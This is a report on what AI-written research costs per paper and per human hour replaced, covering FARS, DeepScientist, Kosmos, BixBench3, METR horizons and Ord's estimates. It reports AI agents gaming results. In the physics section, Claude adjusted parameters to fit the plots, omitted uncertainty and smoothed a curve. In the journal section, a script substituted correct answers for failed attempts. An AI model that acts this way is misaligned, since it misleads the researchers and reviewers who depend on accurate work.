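The agents kept a record linking 1.92 million numbers in their papers to the files they came from. When other agents recalculated a sample of the main results from saved files, every result matched. The agents also reported their failures, claiming support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies. However, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect made the basic statistical error of treating this as proof that there was no effect.

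### How the agents' papers compared with human work

Two Gemini models gave scores out of 10 to 202 of the agents' papers and 202 similar human preprints, without being told who had written them. The table gives the agents' average minus the human average.

| Quality | Difference |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Rigor of experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
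| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage in rigor came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing the agents' work as more rigorous than human research. The advantage may reflect how the first laboratory organized its work more than what AI agents can generally do.

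Another reason for caution is that the judges read only the text of the papers. In a separate part of the study, all 21 text-only judging setups failed a basic check that used papers with the words scrambled. A judge that fails this check may be rewarding careful wording instead of the quality of the experiments.

A closer comparison found a much larger gap in novelty. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 papers on the subject from leading conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a test or a way of framing the problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the best existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. The agents usually found a problem in a small test they had built and stopped there. Part of this gap comes from selection,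 since the conferences had already rejected many human papers and nobody had filtered the agents' studies in the same way. The gap still fits the FARS results, where contribution was the weakest of the quality scores.

### What it cost to check the work

The cost Maier reports is for reviewing. In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model charges, or just under four cents each. A cost per study would also include what all 35 laboratories spent on models and processors.

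Reviews cost only four cents each, but the ones based on text alone were not much use. In one test, the journal's text-only reviewers found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because their authors had disclosed the limitation. The reviewers' balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Reading the code worked much better. When the reviewers stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the agent acting as editor inspected the code of three submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each, including a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that the test answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%,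 and the result was no longer significant.

Another editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. About half of the major criticisms were therefore serious enough to overturn a paper's conclusion, but identifying them required a new analysis. For systems like FARS, such tests could make yield estimates more reliable without a human reviewer for every paper, although each test adds token and computing costs.

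## Projects in which experiments, search or revision cost more than the writing

Writing the report took about three quarters of Agent Laboratory's budget with two of its models, while FARS probably spent about 70% of its budget on GPUs. The first draft's share of the cost depends on how much other work a project needs, such as running long simulations, testing hundreds of ideas to find one that works, revising repeatedly, or having experts check the work for many hours. The estimates below use $2 per GPU-hour and $50 per hour of human work unless a source implies another rate.

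### Physical simulation

*MatHarness* describes a single project on copper-zinc catalysts, which industry uses to make methanol. The system investigated whether zinc atoms in copper move to the surface when molecules from the reaction attach to it. It used density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics. The project needed 191 DFT runs, including tests and restarts, at an average of five GPU-hours each. The total of about 970 GPU-hours would cost $1,940.

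The system couldn't avoid this cost by using a faster method. It first screened 171 arrangements of atoms with a machine-learning approximation, which suggested that most molecules hardly affected the zinc. But DFT showed that the molecules made zinc less likely to move to the surface in 14 of 17 cases. The system then used the approximation only to decide which DFT calculations to run first.

Checking the conclusions took still more simulation. According to the draft, the shape of the surface determined whether formate attracted or repelled zinc. An auditing agent found that the two surfaces also differed in how densely formate covered them. New calculations at matching densities overturned the claim. Skipping them would have lowered the paper's cost but left the error in place.

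The developers estimate that model use cost a few tens of dollars at most, which is probably too low at list prices. They kept no full token record, partly because they paid for some models by subscription. They assume that the most expensive call cost 0.6 cents, which would buy only 1,200 tokens of new input for Claude Opus 4.8. In their estimate, they also mention calls for auditing, discussion, novelty checks and writing, but not the roughly 10,000 turns in which an agent carried out the research.

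If that agent ran on Opus 4.8 and re-read 100,000 tokens each turn, the re-reading alone would have cost $500. Re-reading made up a little over half of the bill in the autoformalization project, so all of this agent's tokens might cost about $900 at list price. GPU time would still be the largest cost, but it would be twice the cost of the tokens instead of a hundred times.

### Thousands of ideas for 21 successes

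*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for better methods on three problems: finding which AI agent caused a team of agents to fail, speeding up language models, and detecting AI-written text. For each problem, the system started from a published method and its code. One model proposed ideas, and another scored each idea from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and the value of exploring it. The system then tested the idea with the highest total score. If the new method beat the old one, the system ran further experiments and could write a paper.

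DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and had 21 successes. Weng and colleagues give the unit costs and a total of about $100,000. The table is based on the assumption that all 21 successes went through the final stage.

| Item | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 5,000 | $5 | $25,000 |
| Model use for tests | 1,100 | $20 | $22,000 |
| Further experiments on successes | 21 | $100 | $2,100 |
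| Final reports | 21 | $50 | $1,050 |
| Remainder, probably GPU time | 20,000 GPU-hours | $2.50 | $50,000 |

The remainder works out to $2.50 per GPU-hour, the same rate *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI scientists, uses for its own GPU time. GPUs and models therefore each accounted for about half of the budget, and writing accounted for about 1%.

Each success cost about $4,800 and took 238 ideas, 52 tests and 950 GPU-hours. The GPU figure may include a lot of idle time. A typical test ran for 70 minutes on what Weng and colleagues count as about one GPU, so 52 tests would need only about 60 GPU-hours. If they had paid for just those hours, each success would have cost about $2,500. Neither cost includes the three experts who supervised the system, or the work of reproducing the published methods before the system started.

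The best new method for speeding up language models raised output by only 1.9%, from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second. The gains on the other two problems were larger, and three of the successes were successive improvements in detecting AI-written text. The project cost about $33,000 for each of the three problems. In 2026, Google's ScientistTwo spent about $4,700 for each published result it beat. The two projects worked on different problems, but the comparison suggests that this kind of search has become much cheaper.

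The system produced five papers, or $20,000 per paper if the whole cost is divided among them. Three human reviewers gave them an average of 5.00 out of 10, close to the 5.08 average for all ICLR 2025 submissions. No paper reached an average of 6, the score for a borderline acceptance. The reviewers liked the ideas but often found too few experiments to support them, so papers of conference quality would probably have cost more.

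Better coding would have lowered the cost per success. In a sample of 300 failed tests, about 60% stopped early because of implementation errors. If the same share applied to all failures, only about 450 of the 1,100 tests properly tested the idea, and 21 of those succeeded. At that rate, 1,100 working tests would have produced about 51 successes at roughly $2,000 each. A 2026 system, with fewer software errors, should waste less of its budget on failed runs.

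The number of ideas needed also depends on how ambitious the goal is. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports trying about ten ideas for each success. The goal was just one improvement per published paper, and people rejected some of the ideas before testing.

### Whether more experiments buy better results

Weng and colleagues also measured how many successes their system had in a week with different numbers of GPUs. It had one success with four GPUs, which took about 670 GPU-hours, and eleven with 16 GPUs, which took about 240 GPU-hours each. They attribute the efficiency partly to sharing findings between parallel searches. But each result comes from a single week, and one or two more successes with four GPUs would change the comparison a lot.

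Spending more on a single attempt seems to help less. *Scientist World* (2026) compared agents' scores on research tasks with the GPU-hours and turns they used, and found correlations between −0.22 and 0.22. This is consistent with DeepScientist's results, since more searches give a system more chances to find a good idea, while a longer search may only refine a bad one.

How agents organize their work can affect their results more than how long their experiments run. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested several systems by giving them the research questions from three published papers but withholding the findings. In Du and Chung's own system, Station, six agents choose their own directions, and a supervising agent discourages them from switching to easier questions. Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for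 OpenAI's Codex and 14.4% to 20.6% for AI Scientist-v2. Every system had the same total experiment time, so if Station cost more to run, the extra money went on tokens.

### Revising an existing paper

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied revision separately from the original research. It used 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers, along with the papers' code. An agent read the conference reviews, changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the paper. An automated reviewer then criticized the new version, and the agent revised it again, for five rounds in total.

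Revising a human-written paper took about nine GPU-hours and cost $65, or $13 per round. If the $65 includes GPU time at $2 an hour, the GPUs cost $18 and the models $47. The total was about seven times the cost of producing a whole ResearchArena paper ($9) and more than twice that of an AI Scientist-v2 run ($25), partly because the agent had to work with a full-sized research project, while the cheaper systems could choose small experiments.

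The developers' own reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revisions 6.53. The Stanford reviewer, which gave the agent no feedback, scored them at 5.50 and 6.15 on average. The number of papers it scored at 6 or more rose from three to 19, at a cost of about $120 for each additional paper.

Choosing the best of five versions exaggerates the gain, because some versions score well by chance. Vats and colleagues list every score from their own reviewer for ten randomly chosen papers. The originals averaged 5.3, the best revisions 6.6 and the final revisions 5.8. A researcher who paid for all five rounds and submitted the last version would have gained an average of 0.5 points instead of 1.3. Neither reviewer saw the code behind the new results.

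Revision fixed 128 of 150 weaknesses in the experiments, evidence or writing, but only 2 of 18 in the originality or importance of the idea. The second figure is low partly because Vats and colleagues told the agent not to replace a paper's main contribution. In their separate sample of 500 rejected papers, 48% had been rejected for problems of execution alone. Spending another $65 on any of the rest would probably do little good without a better idea.

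### Physics, mathematics and finance

In theoretical physics, the largest cost can be an expert's time. In *Vibe physics*, Harvard professor Schwartz describes a two-week project in December 2025 in which Claude Opus 4.5 did the calculations and wrote the paper. Schwartz gave it only written instructions. The paper was about a point in particle-collision data where the usual approximations fail.

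The project used 27.5 million input tokens, 8.6 million output tokens and about 40 hours on ordinary processors. At Opus 4.8's list prices, the tokens would cost about $350. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on supervision, which would cost $2,500 to $3,000 at $50 an hour and more at a professor's salary. The input count probably excludes earlier text that the model processed again with each message, since 27.5 million tokens over 51,248 messages is only about 540 per message. Including that text could add several hundred dollars, but supervision would still be the largest cost.

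Without that supervision, the paper would have been wrong. Claude produced a professional-looking 20-page draft in three days, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match, left out part of the uncertainty in one plot and smoothed the curve. The formula the whole paper depended on was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to find that error, and Claude fixed it after a short instruction. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but all three models sometimes missed the same terms.

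*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) treats human supervision as the main cost to reduce. It estimates that turning a strong idea in machine-learning theory into a solid manuscript often takes about 1,000 prompts, and its system is meant to need no more than ten. At three minutes per prompt and $50 an hour, 1,000 prompts would take 50 hours and cost $2,500. Ten would cost $25, but someone would still have to check the proofs.

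*PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a mathematics paper, includes a table of its AI use by task. Drafting and correcting the paper with Claude Opus 5.5 would have cost $15.92 at list prices, and a later revision with a GPT-6 model $2.08. The table gives no price for some of the mathematical work, including a derivation and a review, because the software didn't report enough detail about token use. The $18 total therefore mostly covers writing, and the full cost of the research is unknown.

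Finance papers can cost much less because they can use existing market data. *ZeroPaper* (Lopez-Lira, 2026) puts the cost at about $2 per paper, with no human help during a run. That figure divides the price of a flat-rate subscription among the papers, so the cost at list prices would probably be several times higher. According to Penn State, Mihail Velikov and Robert Novy-Marx generated nearly 400 complete finance papers in about 12 hours. At $50 an hour, spending one hour checking a $2 paper would cost 25 times as much as producing it.

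Some systems need almost no human attention while they work, though their results may still need as much checking afterwards. In the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person only entered an access key and opened a terminal. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before finishing a draft, and an outside critique cost about $2 per run. The agents had to restart 12 times after reaching usage limits, and one run lost up to 6.3 hours waiting.

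### If model prices fell tenfold

A tenfold fall in model prices reduces the total cost by 90% of the models' share:

fall in total cost = 0.9 × (model cost ÷ total cost)

The table applies this to the projects with enough data. It includes human time only for the physics paper, where Schwartz recorded the hours.

| Project | Model use | Computing | Human time | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
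| *PCF All The Way Down*, priced work only | $18 | none listed | not recorded | 90% |
| AppliedScientist, per paper | $47 | $18 | not recorded | 65% |
| DeepScientist, whole project | $50,000 | $50,000 | not recorded | 45% |
| MatHarness, estimated list price | $900 | $1,940 | not recorded | 29% |
| *Vibe physics*, without re-reading | $350 | negligible | $2,750 | 10% |

A FARS paper would cost about a quarter less. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, would cost about 40% less to run, since a full run costs about $300 in model use and $360 in GPU time.

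Projects that train large models would save very little if tokens were free. The ten-week project in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* used about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth $4,800, mostly to test its designs on a large collection of images. It also used tens of millions of tokens. At $5 per million, 50 million tokens would cost $250, and removing that cost would cut the total by less than 5%. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) reports that model use averaged eight cents a day over more than 30 days of experiments. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, running one GPU all day costs $48.

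Computing costs also vary widely within machine learning. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) gives rough figures for a complete automated search, made up of five parallel searches and their tests. A complete search took tens of GPU-hours for predicting how long people will watch a video, hundreds for ranking and reinforcement learning (which trains a model by rewarding good results), and thousands, or at least $2,000, for training language models from scratch.

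GPU time is the main cost in physical simulation and large-scale training. When experiments are small, the main cost is model use, and in theoretical work it is the time of the expert who checks each step.

If cheaper models cut the price of an idea from $5 to 50 cents, DeepScientist's $25,000 would buy 50,000 ideas instead of 5,000. Testing the same share of them would take about 200,000 GPU-hours and cost $500,000 at $2.50 an hour. To benefit from the extra ideas on the same GPU budget, the system would have to reject 98% of them before testing, up from 78%, without discarding the good ones.

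## Estimates of the human hours that an AI paper replaces

Dividing the cost of an AI-written paper by the hours a person would need to produce one of the same quality gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. Developers now report the AI's costs fairly often, but researchers rarely record how long they spend on a paper.

### How long a paper takes a person

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the best measurement. The study had 43 experienced researchers each carry out an assigned idea about language models and write a four-page paper on it. Another 23 people signed up but didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, not including the time it took to come up with the idea. Si and colleagues paid them $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which comes to about $2,660 per paper, or $26 an hour,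 and also covered the computing costs.

Most of these papers fell below conference quality. Expert reviewers, who could see the code, gave an average of 4.0 out of 10 to papers based on human ideas and 3.4 to those based on AI ideas. Human reviewers gave FARS's papers an average of 3.2 on a slightly different scale. The 43 papers are a reasonable human counterpart to a typical FARS paper because their scores are similar and both are short and test one idea.

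Old reader surveys by the magazine The Scientist give a rough estimate of the hours that go into an ordinary published paper. Grimwade's *Publishing Habits* found that 323 readers had published a median of 2.1 papers in the past year. Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* found that 347 readers worked an average of 52 hours a week and spent more than half of that time on experiments, writing and reading. Half of their working time over 48 weeks is about 1,250 hours, which divided by 2.1 papers gives about 600 hours per paper.

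That is one author's share. Four authors working at this rate would spend 2,400 hours on a paper, worth $120,000 at $50 an hour. The estimate includes time on projects that never led to a paper, and probably a lot of laboratory work that a machine-learning paper doesn't need.

Neither source measures how long an acceptable machine-learning paper takes. The examples below assume 300 hours (seven and a half weeks of full-time work), which falls between 103 and 600 hours.

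### The conversion for FARS

If a FARS manuscript replaces 300 hours of human work, it costs about $4 per hour replaced. An acceptable FARS paper costs $33 per hour replaced if 11.4% of the papers are acceptable, and $177 if only 2.1% are. The table also shows the results for the two other estimates of human time.

| What the AI cost covers | AI cost | 103 human hours | 300 human hours | 600 human hours |
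|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average manuscript | $1,120 | $11 | $4 | $2 |
| Acceptable paper, 11.4% yield | $9,800 | $95 | $33 | $16 |
| Acceptable paper, 2.1% yield | $53,200 | $517 | $177 | $89 |

The $4 figure is misleading because it divides the cost of a typical FARS paper by the time a person would need for a better one. The $11 figure compares papers of more similar quality, and it is less than half of what Si and colleagues paid per hour. For acceptable papers, the 300- and 600-hour columns are more appropriate, and their range of $16 to $177 includes most researchers' wages.

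At $50 an hour, 300 hours of human work cost $15,000. FARS would cost the same per acceptable paper if 7.5% of its papers were acceptable. One measured yield is above 7.5% and the other is below it, so the reviews don't show whether FARS is cheaper than a person at this standard.

The hourly cost depends far more on the quality standard than on token prices. A tenfold fall in model prices would make a FARS paper about a quarter cheaper, reducing the hourly cost from $177 to about $132. Using the higher yield instead of the lower one reduces it to $33.

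People also write papers that conferences reject. If each submission takes 300 hours and a conference accepts 32% of them, as ICLR did in 2025, people spend about 940 hours per accepted paper. FARS would then cost $10 or $57 per human hour replaced, depending on the yield. But 940 hours is probably too high, because authors usually revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere instead of starting again.

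Google's newer ScientistTwo costs an estimated $5,600 to $10,200 per acceptable paper, or $19 to $34 per human hour replaced if each paper replaces 300 hours of work. The cost estimate relies on an automated reviewer's scores.

### Kosmos and the six-month estimate

The best-known claim about human time replaced is for Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025. Early users judged that a single run, which cost $200, did about six months of their work. Kosmos produces reports on a dataset rather than finished research papers, so it isn't an end-to-end system in the sense used here.

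*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) is a technical report that describes an AI system of the same name. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, in which agents either search the literature or write and run code to analyze the data. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record, called a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports that link every statement to a publication or a piece of code.

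Seven users estimated how long it would have taken them to reach the findings of a 20-cycle run. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Mitchener and colleagues also made an estimate by counting the items of work in an average run and assuming a time for each.

| Work in one run | Amount | Assumed human time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | 1,500 | 15 minutes each | 375 hours |
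| Analyzing data | 166 analyses | 2 hours each | 332 hours |
| Both | | | 707 hours |

At 174 working hours a month, 707 hours is 4.1 months, and the users' estimate of 6.14 months is about 1,070 hours. The $200 price works out to 28 cents an hour for 707 hours and 19 cents an hour for the users' estimate.

Both figures are far below the cost of an acceptable FARS paper, mainly because the FARS calculation counts only papers that meet a standard, while the Kosmos calculation counts every paper read and every analysis run in full.

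### Activity and contribution

More than half of the 707 hours go to reading, but few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. If a scientist read 100 papers and ran all 166 analyses, the work would take 357 hours, and Kosmos would cost 56 cents per hour replaced. If only half of the analyses were worth running, the work would take 191 hours, and Kosmos would cost $1.05 per hour replaced.

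*How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of unnecessary work. When asked whether it was safe to take two tablets of the allergy drug Claritin in one day, Kosmos used patents and clinical-trial results to build a complex model of how the body processes the drug. An estimate based on the papers and analyses behind that answer could credit Kosmos with days or weeks of human work, although a pharmacist could answer the question in a minute.

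The developers defend the six-month figure in their announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). They acknowledge that people's estimates of time saved are suspect and say they were skeptical of the result themselves, but they point out that their own count also came to several months. That count is weaker support than it seems because it depends on the assumed times. They note that two hours per analysis is in line with estimates of how long a person would take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete, but nobody timed scientists on these analyses.

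Their better evidence comes from three findings by human scientists that Kosmos reproduced. In one case, Kosmos analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled into a protective, hibernation-like state. It identified the same main change in metabolism that the researchers had found in a still-unpublished study. Nine of its top 15 chemicals were also in the researchers' top 15.

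Rodriques and Hinks estimate that the original work behind each of the three findings took about four months. If the scientists worked on it full-time, that is about 700 hours, so a $200 run costs 29 cents per hour of their work. Rodriques and Hinks say they don't know what share of the scientists' time went into these projects. At a quarter of their time, the cost would be $1.15 an hour. The comparison also leaves out the cost of runs that found nothing useful. And Kosmos started with data that people had already collected, so it didn't replace the work with the mice.

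Rodriques and Hinks write that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes" or pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. It is more likely to do this in longer runs. Rodriques and Hinks often run it several times on one objective to see different lines of research. If it took three runs to get one useful set of findings, the cost would be $600, or 85 cents for each human hour replaced, using the developers' count of hours. Mitchener and colleagues argue that Kosmos can be valuable without always being right, because its broad searches can still turn up true and interesting results.

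### How accurate the reports were

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts repeated analyses or searched the literature without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate was much lower for statements that interpreted the results. The counts in the table are inferred from the percentages.

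| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The sample included only 19 interpretive statements, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. These statements also matter most for a paper's conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos made mistakes in them because it tended to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

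Reducing the 707 hours by a fifth to allow for errors would raise the cost only from 28 to 36 cents an hour. But that assumes a scientist already knows which statements are wrong. The accuracy test also didn't measure whether the analyses were worth doing, so an entirely accurate report could still contribute little.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested Kosmos's hypotheses on three problems in radiation biology. It compared each proposed pattern with those that randomly chosen genes produced in the same data.

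The first hypothesis was that the activity of certain DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly a cell responds to radiation. It failed because 76% of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong. The second was that two genes predict other radiation responses. One did no better than many random genes, but the other, CDO1, outperformed more than 99% of them. The third was that a set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return. The set ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets did, but its effect size was unremarkable.

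Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that one of Kosmos's three discoveries was well supported, one was uncertain and one was false. If each problem took one run, the three runs cost $600 in total and produced one well-supported discovery. That discovery still needs testing on new data, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the same datasets as Kosmos. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show why someone has to check a report before using it.

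### The price of a run

Rodriques and Hinks called the $200 launch price "heavily discounted" and expected it to rise, but they didn't say how much a run cost the company. They described Kosmos as working across tens of millions of tokens. At the 92 cents to $5 per million estimated for other projects, 50 million tokens would cost $46 to $250. The company therefore didn't necessarily lose money on each run, and the discount may have been from a planned future price. Even at $2,000 a run, the 707-hour count would give only $2.83 an hour, so the discount matters less than how much of the work was useful.

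Many users paid less than $200 per run. Edison Scientific's *Get Edison* listed a subscription of 650 credits a month for $200, and each run used 200 credits. A subscriber who used the whole allowance would have paid about $62 per run, or 9 cents an hour on the same count. Rodriques and White (2025), in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, confirmed that academics and students would still get 650 credits a month for free.

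These prices are for a version that Edison has since replaced. In May 2026, the company announced a rebuilt Kosmos, ended new sales of the old subscription and asked people to apply for access (Rodriques, 2026, *Building AI-Native Biopharma*). Edison Scientific kept the older version available for a limited time and lists it as Kosmos Legacy, still at 200 credits. Scientists can talk with the new version and give it feedback as it works, which may prevent some wasted analyses, but their time then becomes part of the cost of a run.

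### A later test of complete analyses

*BixBench3*, a newer Edison study (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), measured the cost and correctness of complete analyses. It gave 13 models the raw data, question and methods from each of 20 published biology studies. The agents had to reproduce 138 results, such as tables showing which genes had become more active. An average attempt at one study took 6.8 hours, used 102 million tokens and cost $43.

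The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced an average of 48% of each study's results closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Across all the models, about a third of the results met that standard. Each study had about seven results, so a correct result cost roughly $19 on average. If each result would take a person two hours, as in the Kosmos count, the AI cost about $9.50 per human hour replaced.

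The $9.50 per hour is more than 30 times the 28 cents for Kosmos, mostly because it counts only correct results and doesn't include any reading. The true cost per hour may be lower, since working from raw data probably takes a person longer than two hours per result. The average also includes weak models, and Koch and colleagues found that the best performers cost less than some of the others. But the $9.50 doesn't include the human work of choosing the question and methods.

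### The human work that remains

Someone has to prepare the data before a Kosmos run. Mitchener and colleagues got the best results with clearly labeled, well-formatted data, and changing how they prepared it sometimes changed the findings. The original Kosmos was poor at analyzing raw data and could handle only about 5 gigabytes, while the raw data in BixBench3 averaged 67 gigabytes per study. Paper-writing systems also need preparation. The outside test of The AI Scientist took about 3.6 hours of human work per manuscript, not counting installation.

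Checking a Kosmos run can cost more than the run itself. A run produces three or four accounts of discoveries, each with about 25 claims that together draw on eight or nine agent tasks, so there are about 30 tasks to check. Checking them at half an hour each would take 15 hours and cost $750 at $50 an hour. Repeating them at two hours each would take 60 hours and cost $3,000.

With the more expensive check, a run would cost $3,200, which is $4.50 an hour if the run replaces 707 hours of work, or $17 an hour if it replaces only 191. Kosmos could still be much cheaper than a scientist, if its findings are worth having.

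Mistakes can be hard to notice without expertise in the field. In a study of scarring in the heart, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site, but the site doesn't appear in current databases of predicted sites. Kosmos also failed to complete one requested analysis and moved on to another method. Its main finding still matched the human analysis, so the scientists had to judge that finding separately from the doubtful explanation.

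### How many papers someone has to review

For a system that writes papers, the number of papers to review for each acceptable one is 1 divided by the yield. FARS needs about 9 at the higher yield and 48 at the lower. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey-based estimate of the cost of peer review, gives a median of four hours for a first review and a wage cost of $179. With one review per paper, the cost per researcher-hour replaced is:

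(cost per manuscript + cost per review) ÷ (yield × human hours per acceptable paper)

For FARS at 300 hours, this gives $38 an hour at the higher yield and $206 at the lower. Most papers in the FARS study had more than one review. The table uses the actual number of reviews and assumes that each took four hours.

| | 16 of 140 papers acceptable | 2 of 95 papers acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed per acceptable paper | 8.75 | 47.5 |
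| Reviews per acceptable paper | 17.6 | 118.5 |
| Reviewing time | 71 hours | 474 hours |
| Cost of reviewing | $3,200 | $21,200 |
| Cost of producing the papers | $9,800 | $53,200 |
| Total per hour replaced | $43 | $248 |

At the lower yield, reviewers would spend 474 hours finding one acceptable paper, more than the 300 hours a person is assumed to need to write one. Even if FARS produced its papers for free, reviewing them would cost about $71 per human hour replaced at the lower yield and about $11 at the higher yield.

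Reviews in Si and colleagues' study took an average of 52.5 minutes, much less than four hours, and reviewers received $50 for each. At $50 per review, reviewing would cost about $880 per acceptable FARS paper at the higher yield and $5,900 at the lower.

FARS's papers may take longer to review properly, however, because the code and logs need checking too. *FARS* reports that comments in 44% of the reviews described at least one of eight kinds of integrity problem. Reviewers were more confident about the papers they rated lowest than about those they rated highest, so quick reviews might be enough to reject the worst papers, leaving more time for the promising ones.

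Human papers need reviewing too, so AI papers add only the reviews they need beyond what human papers would. A conference that accepts 32% of human submissions reviews about three papers for each one it accepts. With AI papers, it would have to review nearly three times as many per accepted paper at the higher FARS yield, and about 15 times as many at the lower yield.

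## The cost of an AI hour on tasks that people have been timed on

A second way to price an hour of replaced work is to take smaller tasks that people have been timed on and divide the AI's cost by the hours people took. This avoids guessing how long a whole paper would take a person.

Most of this evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, mainly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time.

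METR's human times understate how much human work a solved task takes. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog post about METR's method, METR paid people extra for speed or success and averaged only the successful attempts, leaving out people who gave up, got the wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. For the longest tasks, the times are more often guesses than measurements, according to the blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. These guesses mattered a lot by early 2026, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

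### Ord's hourly costs

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether AI agents were getting cheaper or more expensive relative to people. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. METR couldn't simply give him the cost of its tests, because it runs each model until more computing stops helping, and sometimes far beyond that point. Its total spending can therefore be many times what the result required.

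Ord used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that shows how long a horizon each model reaches as its spending limit rises. For each model, he found the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he called the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less and less to the horizon.

| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
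| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its plateau begins |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | not given |
| GPT-5 | not given | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at 1.5 hours |

Multiplying each hourly cost by its horizon gives the budget per task. GPT-5 needed about $10 per task to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach a two-hour one, which is about 25 times the money for a horizon less than three times as long. At its full horizon, o3 needed $525 per task and would still fail half the time, while an engineer would finish the same task for $180.

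Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in time horizons came from higher spending, and agents would at first be too expensive to use on the longest tasks they could do.

Ord was cautious about the data because the chart covered few models and METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower. A threefold reduction would bring o3's $350 just below the engineer's $120.

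### The case that hourly costs are low and flat

In 2026, a critic replied to Ord using METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, the critic took the tasks it had solved that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its time horizon, and divided the AI's cost for each task by the human cost. The ratio was typically about 3% for current leading models, and it hadn't risen as models improved. At $120 an hour for an engineer, that is about $3.60 per hour of human work replaced.

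The critic mainly objects that Ord divides the budget for a long task by the length of a shorter one. In METR's chart, the same spending limit applies to every task, and any unfinished run counts as a failure. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a 50% success rate. Solving a few more eight-hour tasks therefore lengthens even a two-hour horizon. So the limit needed to reach a given horizon has to cover the cost of much longer tasks.

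Suppose an agent spends $2 on each task it solves for every hour a human would need. It needs a spending limit of $8 per task to finish four-hour tasks, and its successes on those tasks raise its horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $8 by 1.6 and gives $5 an hour, although no solved task cost more than $2 an hour.

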